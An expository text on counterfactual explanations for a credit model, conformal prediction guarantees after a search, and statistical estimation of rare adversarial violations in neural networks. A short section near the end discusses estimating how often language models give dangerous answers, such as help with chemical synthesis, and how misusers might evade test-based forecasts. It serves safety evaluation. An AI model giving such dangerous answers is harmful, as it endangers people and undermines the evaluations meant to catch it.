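The more cautious target, (1.0, 0.5), is 25 percent further from the applicant than (0.8, 0.4), so she has to change more to guard against retraining that the lender controls. The lender could instead promise to judge her by the old model until a stated date. Retraining before that date would not put her at risk, and she would only need a margin for her own errors. The lender would bear the risk that the old model no longer predicts repayment well.

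## Guaranteeing the outcome at a counterfactual with conformal prediction

If the lender promises to judge the applicant by its current model, she knows which records will be approved, but not whether people with the advised record repay their loans. Conformal prediction gives each case a set of labels guaranteed to contain the true one with a chosen probability, even if the model is poor. The guarantee requires new cases to arise in the same way as old ones, which counterfactuals do not.

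### From past errors to a prediction set

Suppose the lender's score is the log odds of repayment, so a score of 0 means even odds. Split conformal prediction, the simplest version, needs a calibration set of customers whose outcomes the lender knows and whose data it did not use to train the model. Say this set has 99 customers.

For each of these customers, the lender computes how badly the model's score fits what the customer did. This number is called the nonconformity score, or mismatch for short. For neural networks, *CONFEX* takes the network's output for the strongest competing label minus its output for the label in question. With two labels and a log-odds score f(x), this comes to

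mismatch of "repays" = −f(x)

mismatch of "defaults" = f(x)

The lender then sorts the 99 mismatches and takes the 90th smallest as its threshold q. In general, for n customers and a permitted error rate α, the threshold is the mismatch at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. The prediction set for a new applicant contains every label whose mismatch is at most q. If q is 0.7, an applicant with a score above 0.7 gets the set {repays}, one with a score below −0.7 gets {defaults}, and everyone in between gets both labels.

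If the new applicant and the 99 customers are exchangeable, meaning that their joint distribution does not depend on their order, the mismatch of her true label is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 among the 100 mismatches. With 90 percent probability it is therefore among the 90 smallest, in which case her set contains her true label. This guarantee holds even if the model is inaccurate, though more of the sets will then contain both labels.

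The 90 percent is an average over new applicants and calibration sets. For a particular calibration set of 99 customers, coverage typically differs from 90 percent by about three percentage points.

### What a search does to the guarantee

The obvious way to use conformal prediction for counterfactuals is to find the nearest point whose prediction set contains only the desired label. *CONFEX* calls this its naive version. In the loan example, (0.8, 0.4) has a score of 0, and its prediction set contains both labels. The nearest points with the set {repays} lie just beyond (1.36, 0.68), which is 70 percent further from the applicant than (0.8, 0.4). This does not guarantee that someone with that record repays with a probability of 90 percent.

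But that record is not a random draw from the population. Suppose the prediction sets miss the true label for 100 out of 1,000 people, all of them in a region that holds 120. Coverage is 90 percent, as promised. But if a search always ends in that region, the sets miss for 100 out of 120 people, or 83 percent of the time. Searches may well favour such regions, because where the model overrates people's chances of repaying, the approved area extends further towards the people it refuses.

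Requiring a prediction set to contain a single label can raise the error rate even without a search. A set with both labels can't be wrong, so every error occurs in a set with one label or none. If half of all applicants get both labels and the rest get one, a 10 percent error rate overall means a 20 percent error rate among the single-label sets.

With the naive version, lowering the coverage target can push the counterfactual further away. This happens when the model errs less often than α allows, because the threshold q is then negative and points near the decision boundary get an empty set. On Give Me Some Credit, where the network was right about 93.5 percent of the time, the average distance was 0.04 for a coverage target of 92.5 percent and 0.09 for a target of 90 percent.

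### No guarantee at every single input

A guarantee of at least 90 percent coverage at every possible input would solve the problem, because it would hold however the search chose its point. But Vladimir Vovk in 2012, and Rina Foygel Barber and colleagues later, showed that no useful method can provide this guarantee for continuous features without assumptions about the distribution.

The reason is a lack of data at any exact point. A region around (1.36, 0.68) can be so small that the calibration set almost certainly contains nobody from it. The data then look the same whether people in that region always repay or always default. A method that guarantees 90 percent coverage in both cases must include each label, "repays" and "defaults", at least 90 percent of the time. It therefore includes both labels together at least 80 percent of the time, so a lender that needs a single label rarely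 gets one.

### Coverage in a neighbourhood

*CONFEX* settles for coverage near a point instead of at it. It builds on localised conformal prediction, which Leying Guan published in 2023. The threshold at a candidate x′ now depends only on the calibration customers within a distance h of it, called the bandwidth:

q(x′) = the 1 − α quantile of their mismatches, with one infinite value added

The infinite value stands for the new case, whose mismatch is unknown. With fewer than nine neighbours, a 90 percent threshold is infinite, so the set contains both labels and the candidate fails. A 99 percent threshold needs at least 99 neighbours to be finite. The rule therefore keeps counterfactuals out of regions with few neighbours without a separate plausibility term.

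The threshold now varies with the point that the search is looking for, so the search has to compute both together. *CONFEX* does this with a mixed-integer program. Each calibration customer i gets a variable wᵢ that is 1 if the customer is within distance h of the candidate and 0 otherwise. With dᵢ for the distance and M for a very large number, two linear constraints enforce this:

dᵢ ≤ h + M(1 − wᵢ)

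dᵢ ≥ h − M wᵢ

If wᵢ is 1, the first constraint forces the customer to be near and the second has no effect. If wᵢ is 0, it is the other way round. More 0-or-1 variables mark which mismatches lie below the threshold. The model must consist of linear pieces, as ReLU networks and decision trees do. The solver then returns the nearest qualifying point, so there is no search error. (The printed algorithm leaves out the infinite value, so as written, a candidate with no neighbours at all could qualify with almost any threshold.)

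The program grows with the calibration set and soon becomes too slow, so the main experiments use a faster, tree-based version. The tree repeatedly splits the calibration data in two along the feature with the widest range, until no feature's range within a leaf exceeds h. Each leaf stores one threshold. A candidate that lies more than h/2 from the middle of its leaf in any feature gets an infinite threshold.

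The tree version guarantees that, within each leaf, a randomly drawn person's prediction set contains her true label with probability at least 1 − α, averaged over calibration sets. This is a stronger guarantee than ordinary conformal prediction offers, but it still applies to a random person from the leaf, not to the point that the search picks there.

The difference can be as large as before. Suppose a leaf holds 100 people who all default. The model gives 95 of them the set {defaults} and the other five the set {repays}, so coverage in the leaf is 95 percent. A search for a point with the set {repays} can only choose points like those five, so it is wrong every time. The search also chooses between leaves, and it favours those whose thresholds happen to make a single-label set easy to get. This is the same kind of selection that invalidates p-values after a search.

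### Coverage measured after a search

The experiments used Adult, German Credit, Give Me Some Credit and California Housing, with 60 percent of each dataset for training, 20 percent for calibration and 20 percent for testing. The models were neural networks with 50 hidden units and small random forests. The true label of an invented record is unknown, so the researchers also ran a simulated search over real records. For each test case, they found the nearest test record whose prediction set contained only the desired label and checked its true label.

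The table gives the share of correct labels for the neural networks, with a target of 90 percent. The bandwidth is a multiple of the median distance between two records.

| Dataset | Naive version | Tree, bandwidth 0.05 | Tree, bandwidth 0.1 | Tree, bandwidth 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California Housing | 71% | 100% | 94% | 69% |
| German Credit | 56% | no record qualified | 100% | 98% |
| Adult | 77% | 76% | 80% | 77% |
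| Give Me Some Credit | 86% | 14% | 39% | 53% |

The naive version missed the 90 percent target on all four datasets. *CONFEX* concludes that the localised version reaches it with a suitable bandwidth, but this holds only for the first two datasets. On Adult and Give Me Some Credit, no tested bandwidth reached the target with either type of model. Even where the method worked, coverage was sensitive to the bandwidth. On German Credit, it fell from 98 to 39 percent when the bandwidth rose from 0.2 to 0.3. The perfect scores may come from only a handful of records, since few qualify at a small bandwidth and the simulated search can return the same one many times.

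The result of 14 percent is striking because, at that bandwidth, the prediction sets contained the true label for 99 percent of all test records. The leaf with five wrong sets suggests an explanation. Only about 7 percent of the borrowers in Give Me Some Credit fell seriously behind on payments, and the network predicts trouble for very few people. Most searches therefore looked for a record labelled as trouble, and the few they could find were mostly errors. No borrower would want to move in that direction, so a lender that only advises refused applicants might see quite different figures.

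The invented counterfactuals looked more realistic in some cases. On a scale from −1 (an outlier) to 1 (typical of the data), those from the tree version averaged 0.72 on California Housing, compared with 0.38 for the nearest counterfactual, but they were about ten times as far from the original record. They were also much more stable when the researchers shifted that record slightly. On Adult, the tree version scored −0.02 at its best bandwidth for the same target, compared with 0.23 for the search of Wachter and colleagues. Only 70 percent of that search's results were valid, however.

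### Penalties and uncertainty estimates

ECCCo, which Patrick Altmeyer and colleagues published in 2024, uses conformal prediction as a penalty instead of a requirement. It adds two terms to the objective of Wachter and colleagues. One favours records that are typical of the desired class according to the model. The other penalises large prediction sets, measuring their size with a smooth count of the labels so that the search can use its derivatives.

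This avoids the mixed-integer program and works for larger models. But like other penalised searches, ECCCo can stop at a point that still gets both labels or that the model rejects. In the tests of *CONFEX*, roughly one in six of ECCCo's counterfactuals on German Credit and Adult failed to get the desired prediction. ECCCo also takes its threshold from ordinary calibration data, so even a single-label prediction set has no guarantee after the search.

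Sokol, Thies and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification as a Principled Foundation for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, argue for basing the whole search on uncertainty estimates. They distinguish aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from chance in the outcome itself, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from having too little data. To estimate the two, they compare the predictions of several models. With H for entropy, a measure of how undecided a prediction is, the formulas are

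total = H(average prediction)

aleatoric = average of H(each prediction)

epistemic = total − aleatoric

If two models both give an applicant a 50 percent chance of repaying, the total uncertainty is 1 bit, all of it aleatoric. If one says 10 percent and the other 90, the total is still 1 bit, but 0.53 of it is epistemic, and more data would probably reduce that part. A counterfactual with little uncertainty of either kind lies where the classes hardly overlap and the models agree. Sokol and colleagues build two searches, one using only uncertainty and the other also using distance, and report that both are competitive with established methods on tabular data.

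Unlike a conformal guarantee, these estimates are available at any point, including one chosen by a search. But they depend on the type of model. The lender's linear score at (4, 4) is 5, which corresponds to a 99.3 percent chance of repayment. Linear models trained on other customers would mostly agree, so the estimated uncertainty is tiny, even though hardly anyone has such a record. Sokol and colleagues show that a more flexible type of model can be very uncertain where a linear one is confident. Nothing guarantees that the estimated uncertainty matches how often predictions are wrong, and a search for low uncertainty will tend to find points where the estimate is too low.

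### When the shift can be measured

Statisticians had already used conformal prediction for counterfactuals in another sense. Lei and Candès (2020), in *Conformal Inference of Counterfactuals and Individual Treatment Effects*, ask what a person's outcome would be with or without a treatment, such as the lender's money-management course. The calibration data for the outcome with the course come only from people who took it, who may differ from everyone else.

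Suppose half of all applicants have low savings and half have high savings. The lender randomly assigns the course to 80 percent of the low savers and 20 percent of the high savers, so four fifths of those who take it have low savings. If a model's intervals for later savings miss 5 percent of low savers and 30 percent of high savers, they miss 10 percent of the people who took the course but 17.5 percent of all applicants.

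Lei and Candès correct for this by weighting each calibration case by 1/e(x), where e(x) is the probability that someone with features x gets the treatment (the propensity score). Low savers get a weight of 1.25 and high savers a weight of 5, so each group counts for half, as in the population. The method then widens the intervals until the weighted error rate is at most 10 percent, with an allowance for the new case.

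In a randomised trial the weights are known, so the guarantee holds for any sample size and any prediction model. Otherwise the lender has to estimate the weights, and coverage is approximately right in large samples if either the estimated weights or the predicted ranges are accurate. In simulations with 1,000 people and up to 100 features, the intervals' average coverage was very close to the 95 percent target.

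A single optimised point causes a problem for the weights, which are the ratio of how common a record is in the target population to how common it is in the calibration data. If the target is one exact point, the weight is infinite at that point, where there is no calibration case, and zero everywhere else. When the new case has an infinite weight, Lei and Candès's method returns an interval from minus infinity to infinity.

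Considering all refused applicants together does not help, because their naive counterfactuals all lie on the line where the score is 0.7, and the probability that a real customer lies exactly on that line is zero.

A random counterfactual does have a usable ratio. Suppose income and savings are independent and normally distributed, and the average applicant's counterfactual is drawn from the Gibbs distribution with refused draws removed. The counterfactual then has the same distribution as the records the lender approves, so the lender could calibrate on approved customers and get 90 percent coverage for such a draw. The lender would lose the guarantee again by discarding draws whose prediction sets contained both labels.

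The same weighting cannot make up for the lender's lack of repayment records for people it refuses. Their probability of getting a loan, e(x), is 0, so the method cannot narrow down whether the average applicant would have repaid with her current features. If the lender approved a random 2 percent of the people it now refuses, each person approved this way would get a weight of 1/0.02 = 50, and the intervals could become finite.

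### The record and the person

If the lender somehow did have 90 percent coverage at (1.36, 0.68), and the prediction set there was {repays}, it could expect about nine out of ten people with that record to repay. That would show that the model predicts the label correctly at this input, but not that the applicant would repay after moving there. Conformal prediction compares her with people who already have the record, and she may have reached it with her brother's money.

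Lei and Candès can make claims about what happens to someone who acts because their data include people who did act. They also assume that nothing apart from the recorded features influences both who gets the treatment and what the outcome is, and that one person's treatment does not affect another's outcome. Random assignment ensures the first assumption holds.

If the lender offers several courses and recommends the one with the most favourable prediction set, it is selecting again. *Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions* (2026) proves a coverage guarantee for one such case, where a risk-averse rule uses prediction sets to choose an action. A lender that tests a course in a randomised trial can give the applicant an interval for her savings after taking it, without naming a target record.

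## Estimating how likely adversarial inputs are

An adversarial explanation shows one perturbation that changes the model's decision. Such perturbations may be common enough that ordinary data errors would soon produce one, or so rare that only a deliberate search would find one. Conformal prediction does not distinguish these cases, because its guarantee concerns true labels rather than how often a decision changes.

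### Existence, distance and probability

We can ask whether any input within a given radius changes the decision, how far away the nearest such input is, or how probable such an input is under a stated distribution. For the average loan applicant, the nearest approved point is 0.894 away, so no input within a radius of 0.8 changes the lender's decision, but some within a radius of 1 do. If we spread alternatives evenly over a disc of radius 1 around her, the lender would approve 2.0 percent of them. With a radius of 2, it would approve 22.5 percent.

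The distance to the nearest approved point shows whether an approved record exists within any given radius, but not how likely a random alternative is to be approved. If the lender approved only a tiny patch of records around (0.8, 0.4), the nearest approved point would hardly move, yet almost no random alternatives would be approved.

Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, proposed the probability as a measure of robustness. They take a fixed network, a reference distribution for the input X, and a function s that is zero or more exactly when the input violates some requirement, such as keeping the same label. Then

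violation probability = Pr[ s(X) ≥ 0 ]

For a classifier, s is the highest score of any other label minus the score of the original label. For the refused applicant, s is the lender's score.

Formal verification tries to prove that no violation exists. Webb and colleagues object that this is too slow for large networks and that finding a violation doesn't show how robust the network is. They argue that most applications can tolerate some risk, so it is enough to show that the probability of a violation is below an acceptable level.

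Their definition compares the new decision with the old one, so a network that gives the same wrong answer everywhere has a violation probability of zero. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (Wang, Webb and Rainforth, 2019) therefore uses the true label of the original input to assess a whole network. Neither version uses the true label of the altered input, so both can count a correct change of decision as a violation.

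### Why random sampling finds nothing

The simplest estimate of the violation probability is the share of random draws that change the decision. If 10,000 draws produce no change, we can say with 95 percent confidence only that the violation probability is below 3 in 10,000, because 0.9997¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ is about 5 percent.

The true value can be far lower. A small colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, one for each pixel and colour. Suppose we add independent normal noise with standard deviation σ to each value. The squared length of the noise averages 3,072σ², so its length is nearly always close to √3072 σ, or 55.4σ. Let the decision boundary be flat and lie at a tenth of that distance, 5.54σ. As with the applicant who misses her targets, only errors at right angles to the boundary matter, so the violation probability is

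Φ(−5.54) ≈ 0.000000015

or 1.5 in 100 million. The noise is ten times as long as it needs to be, but almost all of it runs parallel to the boundary.

An attack that follows the slope of the score crosses this boundary in one step, while random sampling crosses it about once in 67 million draws. With N draws and violation probability p, the standard error as a share of p is √((1 − p)/(pN)), so a 10 percent error requires 6.7 billion draws. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Rare-Event Simulation for Neural Network and Random Forest Predictors*, explain that the required number of draws grows in proportion to 1/p.

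The problem largely disappears if we only want an average over many images. Wang and colleagues found that one random perturbation per image was often enough, because the images that fail easily dominate the average and the errors for individual images cancel out. Such an average does not show how robust any particular image is.

### Splitting a rare event into common ones

Webb and colleagues adapted multilevel splitting, a method from 1951 that replaces one rare event with a series of common ones. They draw N inputs from the reference distribution, compute s for each, and set a first level that a tenth of the inputs reach. They discard the rest and copy inputs at random from those they kept until they have N again.

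Many of these inputs are now identical, so the method moves each of them in small random steps. A standard rule (Metropolis–Hastings) accepts or rejects each step in a way that preserves the reference distribution, and it rejects any step that takes s below the level. After enough steps, the inputs behave like fresh draws from the part of the distribution above the level. The method then sets a new level that a tenth of these inputs reach, and repeats the process until the level is 0. The estimate is the product of the shares:

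Pr[s ≥ 0] = Pr[s ≥ L₁] × Pr[s ≥ L₂ given s ≥ L₁] × … × Pr[s ≥ 0 given s ≥ the last level]

An event with a probability of one in a billion takes nine stages, each with a probability of one in ten. In the photograph example, the levels would lie about 1.28σ, 2.33σ, 3.09σ, 3.72σ, 4.26σ, 4.75σ and 5.20σ from the original image in the direction of the boundary. One random perturbation in 10 million reaches the last level, and 15 percent of those cross the boundary at 5.54σ.

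With 10,000 inputs and 1,000 steps per stage, estimating the probability of a one-in-a-billion event takes about 80 million runs of the model. If the inputs at each stage were independent, the standard error would be about 9 percent of the estimate. Plain sampling would need about 120 billion runs for the same precision.

If no violation exists, the levels never reach 0 and the method would run forever. Webb and colleagues therefore stop once the running product falls below a chosen minimum, and report zero. A reported zero means only that the method found nothing more probable than this minimum. An estimate above zero is firmer evidence because it means the method found actual violations.

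The first test of the splitting method used a small network that predicts from six numbers whether two cars will collide. Formal verification had already shown that the network could violate 172 of 500 requirements. Splitting found violations of all 172 and estimated a zero probability of violation for the other 328. Plain sampling with 10 billion draws missed eight of the 172 and took about three minutes per requirement, compared with a typical three seconds for splitting.

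On larger image classifiers, the estimates agreed with plain sampling when violations were common enough for plain sampling to work. For rarer violations, there was nothing to compare them with. Photographs required more random steps than handwritten digits, which have about a quarter as many values per image.

Another experiment shows that a probability can be more informative than a yes-or-no answer. Webb and colleagues trained a digit classifier to resist changes of up to 0.1 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, and estimated its violation probabilities during training. The network became more robust to changes of up to 0.2, but its robustness to changes of up to 0.3 began to fall after about 20 passes through the data.

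### Missing a region

The small random steps are also a weakness. Suppose s rises gradually towards one region of violations with a probability of one in a billion. A separate pocket of violations has a probability of one in a million, but s is very low all around it. The chance that any of the first 10,000 inputs lands in the pocket is 1 percent. In the other 99 percent of runs, no input can get there later, because its small steps would have to pass through inputs that the method rejects. The estimate is then one in a billion, which is a thousand times too low.

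In the remaining 1 percent of runs, the input in the pocket survives every stage and its copies come to make up most of the sample. The estimate is then about one in 10,000, a hundred times too high. Almost every run gives an estimate that is far too low, although the average over all runs is about right.

Webb and colleagues repeated their estimates 30 times and found very little variation. In this example, there is a 74 percent chance that all 30 runs would miss the pocket and still agree closely with one another. Webb and colleagues acknowledge that the random steps explore the space imperfectly and that taking more of them improves the estimate, but more steps would help here only if they were also large enough to jump the gap. Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial examples as lying in pockets like this one.

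Importance sampling avoids the random steps. It draws from a distribution that produces violations often, and weights each violation by its density under the reference distribution divided by its density under the distribution it was drawn from. In the photograph example, we can centre the noise on the nearest point of the boundary. Half of the draws then cross the boundary, and about 630 draws give a standard error of 10 percent, whereas plain sampling needs 6.7 billion. With this kind of noise, the most probable violation is also the nearest one, so a counterfactual search can find the centre.

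A curved or broken boundary may need several sampling centres, which Bai and colleagues call dominating points. For ReLU networks and random forests, they find the most probable violation with a mixed-integer program, exclude everything on the far side of a plane through it, and repeat the search until no violations remain. They then sample from a mixture centred on these points. They prove that the number of draws needed for a given relative precision does not grow exponentially as the event becomes rarer.

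If the search for centres misses one, the estimate can be wrong without any sign of it. Suppose the photograph example has a second boundary, equally far away in the opposite direction. The true probability is then twice as high, but draws centred on the first boundary practically never reach the second, so the estimate stays at 1.5 in 100 million. If a draw did reach it, its weight would be about 10²⁰ and it would dominate the estimate.

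In *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2021) argue that leaving out less important dominating points often does no harm. A second boundary at 7σ, for instance, would add less than 0.01 percent to the probability. But ten thousand such boundaries in different directions would nearly double it, and a large network could have that many. The researchers warn that the estimate may be too low, and consider it safer to include every dominating point where finding them all is feasible.

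### Estimating the nearest distance from slopes

Like any search, an attack gives only an upper limit on the distance to the nearest violation. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, wanted a lower limit that did not depend on any attack. Let g be the current label's score minus another label's score. If this gap can shrink by at most L per unit of distance, no input closer than g/L can close it. In the loan example, g is 1 and L is √1.25, so the lower limit is 0.894, which equals the exact distance to the nearest violation.

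A neural network's slope varies, so L has to be the steepest slope anywhere within the search radius R. The lower limit is then g/L or R, whichever is smaller. A random sample of points almost never includes the steepest one, so the steepest slope in the sample underestimates L and makes the limit too high.

The method of Weng and colleagues, CLEVER, tries to correct for this with extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima. A classical theorem says that the largest of many independent draws, suitably rescaled, can approach only three families of distributions. CLEVER uses the reverse Weibull family, which has a finite upper end a:

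Pr[steepest slope in a batch ≤ y] = exp( −((a − y)/b)ᶜ ), for y < a

Weng and colleagues draw 500 batches of 1,024 points, record the steepest slope in each batch, fit a, b and c to the 500 values, and use a to estimate L. A goodness-of-fit test rejected this family for almost no images. But the test can only check the fit to sampled slopes, and a is larger than all of them.

On ResNet-50, a widely used photograph classifier, the CLEVER score for a randomly chosen wrong label averaged 0.30, while the C&W attack needed an average change of 0.65. These averages are consistent with the score being a lower limit, which can never exceed a distance at which an attack has succeeded. On Inception-v3, another photograph classifier, the score exceeded the distance of the C&W attack for up to 25 percent of the images. Weng and colleagues point out that the differences were fairly small, but the score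 is still not a valid lower limit for those images, and a better attack might show that it is wrong for others too.

Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objected that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound", and gave an example in which the estimate fails completely. In it, a network first rounds every pixel to one of 255 levels, which barely changes its predictions or how easy it is to fool. But a rounded value stays constant between jumps, so the slope is zero at almost every randomly sampled point. CLEVER therefore gives the network an extremely high robustness score.

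The theory behind CLEVER does not cover functions that jump, so Goodfellow replaced the jumps with steep ramps. The steeper the ramps, the less likely a random point is to land on one. Images require extremely steep ramps, because a single pixel on a ramp is enough to reveal a large slope, but the theory sets no limit on steepness. He also noted that numerical rounding can have the same effect by accident, and that CLEVER gives no warning when it does.

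Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) reply in *On Extensions of CLEVER* that the method is for network designers, who know whether the network rounds its input. A designer can round the image as usual but ignore the rounding step when computing slopes, because a rounded image is nearly the same as the original. They tested this on 100 photographs with a 121-layer network. For the most easily confused label, the average score was 0.142 without rounding and 0.102 with coarse rounding, so rounding no longer made the network look more robust.

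The reply answers the staircase example, but Goodfellow had already granted that a user who knows about the staircase can remove it. The reply offers no way to detect an unknown problem of the same kind, and the result is still an estimate of a limit. The same paper introduces a second version of CLEVER that uses the slope at the original image and the greatest curvature around it. This version also extrapolates from random points to estimate the curvature, so it can fail in the same way.

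### Training against noise or against attacks

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, compared 13 ways of training image classifiers, using 229 networks. They measured both accuracy under attack and probabilistic robustness, which is 1 minus the violation probability. These are the results for one type of network on CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes:

| Training | Correct on unaltered images | Correct under C&W attack | Stays correct under noise of up to 0.03 | Stays correct under noise of up to 0.12 |
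|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9% | 0.0% | 97.6% | 47.1% |
| With random noise | 94.2% | 0.0% | 99.1% | 70.5% |
| With attacks | 83.8% | 49.2% | 99.6% | 94.9% |

The C&W attack fools the ordinary network on every image, but slight random noise almost never does. *PRBench* concludes that training against attacks improves resistance to noise "for free", and suggests that there may be little practical need for separate methods to train noise resistance.

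But the noise columns include only images that the network classified correctly before the noise was added, so they leave out the 16 percent of unaltered images that the network trained with attacks gets wrong. If we multiply by the accuracy on unaltered images, this network is right for about 84 percent of all images under the weaker noise, compared with 93 percent for the other two. Under the stronger noise it leads with about 80 percent, compared with 66 percent for training with noise and 45 percent for ordinary training.

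The probabilities also depend on the kind of noise. At a size of 0.12, the ordinary network's answer stays correct for 47 percent of draws with uniform noise, but only 31 percent with normally distributed noise. All the noise in these tests changes each pixel independently, unlike fog or a scratched lens.

Resistance to noise also seems easier to learn from limited data. Alexander Robey and colleagues proved in 2022 that, for some classes of models, learning to withstand every perturbation takes far more training examples than learning to withstand all but a small share of perturbations. In the *PRBench* results for CIFAR-10, the network trained with attacks was 25 percentage points more accurate on its training images than on new ones when both were attacked. The network trained with noise was 5 points more accurate on its training images than on new ones when both had slight noise added.

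Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026), in *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, try to raise probabilistic robustness directly. Starting from the Gibbs form of the adversarial distribution, they prove a lower limit on it. They write this limit in terms of how far apart two distributions are, but it simplifies to

Pr[no violation] ≥ 1 − (average loss under noise) / (smallest loss at any violation)

The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the true label. If another label is at least as probable, the true label's probability is at most one half, so the loss is at least 0.69. An average loss of 0.07 under noise therefore guarantees that at least about 90 percent of perturbations are harmless. To guarantee that fewer than one in a million are harmful, the average loss would have to be below 0.0000007. This bound may be useful for training, but it can hardly certify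 that harmful perturbations are rare.

The training method generates adversarial examples with a noisy search and gives less weight to the most extreme ones. On CIFAR-10, one network trained this way kept its correct answer under 80.6 percent of strong random perturbations, compared with 77.0 percent for ordinary adversarial training. However, it was less accurate under one standard attack, at 32.5 percent compared with 45.8 percent.

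It is doubtful how much the weights contribute. In the paper's example setting, an image whose loss is higher by 5 gets only 0.5 percent less weight. Removing the weights still lowered one network's robustness from 67.1 to 64.0 percent, while another's stayed at 59.8 percent. The paper reports no margins of error for these results, so some of the differences may be due to chance in training.

Fabiano Veglianti and colleagues applied the same reasoning to counterfactuals in 2025. They consider the probability that a random perturbation within a distance ε of an input changes its label, which is a violation probability. They argue that it tends to rise when a model overfits, meaning that it fits accidents of its training data too closely. If so, counterfactuals are easier to find for an overfitted model but less likely to reflect patterns that hold beyond the training data. A high probability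 for one applicant does not prove overfitting, however, because she may be a borderline case.

### Rare outputs of language models

Rare failures matter more when a model answers many requests. A language model that gives a dangerous answer to one request in 10 million would probably give none in a test of 100,000 requests, but it would give about 100 in a billion. Text has no obvious equivalent of adding a little noise to a pixel, so the reference distribution has to be over whole prompts.

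Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton studied this problem in 2024 with small language models. They fixed a distribution over prompts and estimated how often a model would choose a particular rare word or word fragment next. Some methods used importance sampling, which searches for prompts that lead to the rare output. Other methods fitted a distribution to the model's internal numbers and extrapolated it. Both did better than plain sampling, and importance sampling did best. The rare output was easy to check for, but researchers would have to define a dangerous answer before they could estimate its probability.

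In 2025, Erik Jones and colleagues at Anthropic forecast language model failures during deployment. For each prompt in a test set, they estimated the probability that the model would show an unwanted behaviour, such as helping with a dangerous chemical synthesis. They then extrapolated from the highest of these probabilities to larger numbers of prompts. The forecasts could work for up to a thousand times as many prompts as the test set contained. Like CLEVER, this method infers an extreme from the largest values in a sample. However, it works only for prompts like those in the test set, and users trying to misuse the model may write very different ones.

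### Accidents and opponents

Wang and colleagues defend average robustness with the example of a network that diagnoses diseases from medical images. Hospitals use different equipment, which adds different random noise. One network might withstand every small perturbation for 80 percent of patients but often fail under random noise for the other 20 percent. Another might withstand 95 percent of random perturbations overall, even though an attack could fool it for many more patients. Without an attacker, the second network would misdiagnose fewer people. Wang and colleagues present their measure as a complement to worst-case robustness.

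A small violation probability offers little protection against an attacker who searches for violations. If training moved the boundary in the photograph example 10 percent further away, random noise would cross it about 27 times less often, but an attacker would only need a change 10 percent larger. Webb and colleagues concede that their method may be unsuitable against an effective attacker, because violations may be too rare for it to find or may even have a probability of exactly zero.

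The lender that records income twice faces both accidental and deliberate gaps between the two figures. A certain gap would get an average applicant approved, but only about one honest applicant in 20 trillion would have it. If one applicant in 1,000 falsifies the form to create that gap, it occurs 20 billion times as often as it would by accident. The overall risk then depends almost entirely on how many applicants cheat.
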